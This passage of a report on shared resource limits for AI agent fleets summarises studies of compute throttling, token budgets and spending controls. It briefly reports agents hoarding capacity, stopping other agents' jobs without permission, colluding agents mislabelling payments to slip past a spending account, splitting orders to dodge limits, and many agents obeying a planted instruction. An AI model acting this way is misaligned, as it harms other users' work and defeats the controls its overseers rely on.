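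Throttling was worst with the prompt that had agents put their own quality first, but it occurred with all three prompts. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back. Three repetitions per prompt are too few to estimate the size of the differences reliably. Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need hard limits as well as better prompts.

A different allocation rule might also work. The server could guarantee each agent up to 4 teraflops and share out only what others leave unused. If one agent requested 8 while everyone else requested 4, they would all receive 4. An agent could still ask for more than it needed, but it could no longer reduce anyone else's allocation below 4.

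### Tokens, credits and connections

Agents that use a language model over the internet also share its capacity. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes dedicated hardware, priority access and the standard service, in which customers share capacity and speed varies with load. Agents on the standard service can therefore slow each other down even if they belong to different companies. Agents on the same account also share its limits on requests and tokens, the pieces of text in which such services measure use.

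*HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 agents working at the same time through one Anthropic account key and one network connection point. Three of them failed and lost work that had used about 135,000 tokens. Two had their connections reset, and the third received a gateway error. Services normally return a different error when a quota is used up, so these failures are better evidence of overload somewhere along a shared connection than of an exhausted budget.

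*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical case in which agents exhaust a shared budget. An organisation gives its agents a pool of credits for an online service and refills it every day. Each agent uses the service whenever this helps with its own task. The credits run out long before the next refill, and all the tasks stall, including those that needed few credits.

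Saving credits in such a pool only moves their use to later in the day. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 credits. Eight need 50 each, and the other two could use 500 each. If the two heavy users go first, they take everything. A cap of 100 per agent protects the other eight, but the ten agents then use only 600 credits. If unused credits expire, the remaining 400 are wasted even though the two heavy users could have used them. A better rule would guarantee each agent 100 credits and release whatever is still unclaimed late in the day.

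Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can solve the problem between organisations, because agents that hold back lose out to those that do not. They recommend controls such as quotas, prices, rationing and automatic slowdowns when total use passes a threshold. They also advise keeping the exact threshold secret so that agents cannot plan around it. However, secrecy also prevents agents that want to stay within the limit from planning for it.

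### Spending a budget on the right work

A group can stay within its budget and still spend it badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each group of 4 to 16 agents a shared overnight token budget. Each agent worked for a different researcher, who told it what the jobs were for and when they were due. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens in total, but the budget was 100 million.

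The value of the work depends on which parts are finished. Some jobs have ten parts, each worth less than the one before, and the first three account for 63% of the total value. Others have two stages, and the second cannot be done without the first. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of its completed work, as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
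|---|---|---|
| One agent works for all the researchers | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per researcher, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per researcher, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger groups scored lower, and many of their agents did nothing. Among Sonnet's agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Lower scores were most strongly associated with tokens used on work that nobody finished. Overuse by each agent therefore explains only part of the loss.

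The agents could also stop each other's jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often did so without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while those running on Opus never did. Within the same scenario, groups usually scored higher in runs where this happened. The time-out beam in the orchard had a similar effect. The researchers whose jobs were stopped would be unlikely to call this cooperation, but a rule against it might lower the group's total unless something else set priorities.

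Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a leader, which had no jobs of its own and directed the other agents, raised the scores of both Claude models at every group size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than a single agent working for everyone. In some versions only the leader could start or stop jobs, while in others it could only give advice, so taking control away from the other agents was not essential.

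In a related test, four agents submitted software changes through one or two shared testing machines before a deadline. The agents captured about 80% of the possible value, compared with more than 90% for a single agent. They reached 97% when everyone knew the order of priority and a leader dropped the last change from the list at the start. Opus agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the order. The groups lacked an agreed order of jobs, which a cap on each agent's tokens would not have provided.

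### A limit for each agent or for all of them

A company that lets agents spend money faces a similar choice between limiting each agent and limiting the total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents as simple random processes, not language models. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company can tolerate losing $250,000 over a trading day on purchases it cannot fully cancel or recover. On average, it recovers 75% of an order's value.

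In quiet periods an agent rarely buys anything. A price alert then makes every agent a hundred times as likely to place an order at each step, for 50 of the 1,000 steps. Every order stays within the individual limits, yet the fleet's losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. Losses grew in proportion to the number of agents, reaching 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000, while a fleet of ten stayed within it. Each agent adds losses equal to nearly 5% of the limit, so about twenty agents would reach it.

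Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's alternative is a shared account. Before an order goes through, a program outside the agents charges it to the account and blocks it if the balance would exceed the company's limit. The charge is 52% of the order's value, a loss that only 5% of orders exceed. With this account, no run went over the limit and losses averaged 48% of the limit, whatever the size of the fleet.

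Individual limits that added up to the total could give the same protection, but equal limits would block most orders even when no other agent was buying. Splitting $250,000 equally among 50 agents gives each $5,000, which at a charge of 52% allows an order of only about $9,600. The typical order was about $15,000. A shared account avoids this problem by letting busy agents use money the others haven't used.

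It also blocks useful orders. With the limit at $250,000, the account let through all the ordinary orders placed before the price alert but only 14% of those the alert caused. Once the budget was spent, later orders had to wait until the next refill, even if they were unrelated to the alert. A larger budget lets more orders through but weakens the protection. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler doubled it, losses exceeded the company's limit in 33% of runs.

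Limiting only the total can also start a race, because agents gain by claiming the budget early, as halibut crews did under a common catch limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a rule that no agent may use more than 5% of the shared budget. In a fleet of 50, an equal share would be 2%, so the rule still lets agents use some of what others leave, while the account limits total spending. The rule reduced the amount that a group of colluding agents could spend from $459,000 to $200,000. In another test, where one team misbehaved, giving each team a separate limit raised the proportion of an innocent team's orders that went through from 48% to 89%.

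Agents can also easily evade limits on single orders by splitting a large order into many small ones, a form of the substitution seen in fisheries. The shared account resists this because it adds up the charges across all orders. A rule that stops all purchases once losses reach the limit does worse because it acts only after the money is spent. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the rule detected them immediately, and 2.2 times when detection took 50 steps.

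### Wrong prices and shared shocks

A shared account limits total charges, so it protects the company only if the charges reflect real losses. When the account is full, charges of $250,000 represent orders worth about $481,000. If the company recovers 75% of that, it loses $120,000, well within its limit. If the charges are half what they should be, the account lets through orders worth $962,000, and the expected loss rises to $240,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that chance then pushed losses over the limit in 32% of runs. Charges that are too high are safer but block more spending. At four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed spending went through.

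Agents can cause the same error on purpose. When colluding agents labelled final payments as refundable, the account charged too little for them, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore want a trusted program to classify each order from the tool and the receipt, and to charge the highest plausible rate for any order it cannot classify. This moves the risk from the agents to whoever maintains the list of order types.

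Correlated losses are harder to price. Charging 52% for every order leaves a large margin when losses are independent, because few orders go badly at the same time. But if the event that makes all the agents buy also cuts the recovery rate from 75% to 25%, all their orders go badly together. An account filled with orders placed during such a shock would lose about $361,000, although the recorded charges would still total $250,000. In 59% of simulation runs, losses exceeded the limit while the account showed no sign of trouble.

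Raising the charges during a shock helps only if the program detects the shock almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. With a delay of ten, the adjustment made no difference because the agents had committed most of the money by then. A permanently higher charge would avoid the delay but block more orders on quiet days.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of agent tests to find out whether real agents act together in this way. Whether an agent took an action such as paying or deleting depended mostly on its task. When several agents with different tasks read the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. This supports the assumption that a common message can make many agents act at once. But the tests involved no real purchases, so they do not show how often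 the resulting losses would rise together.
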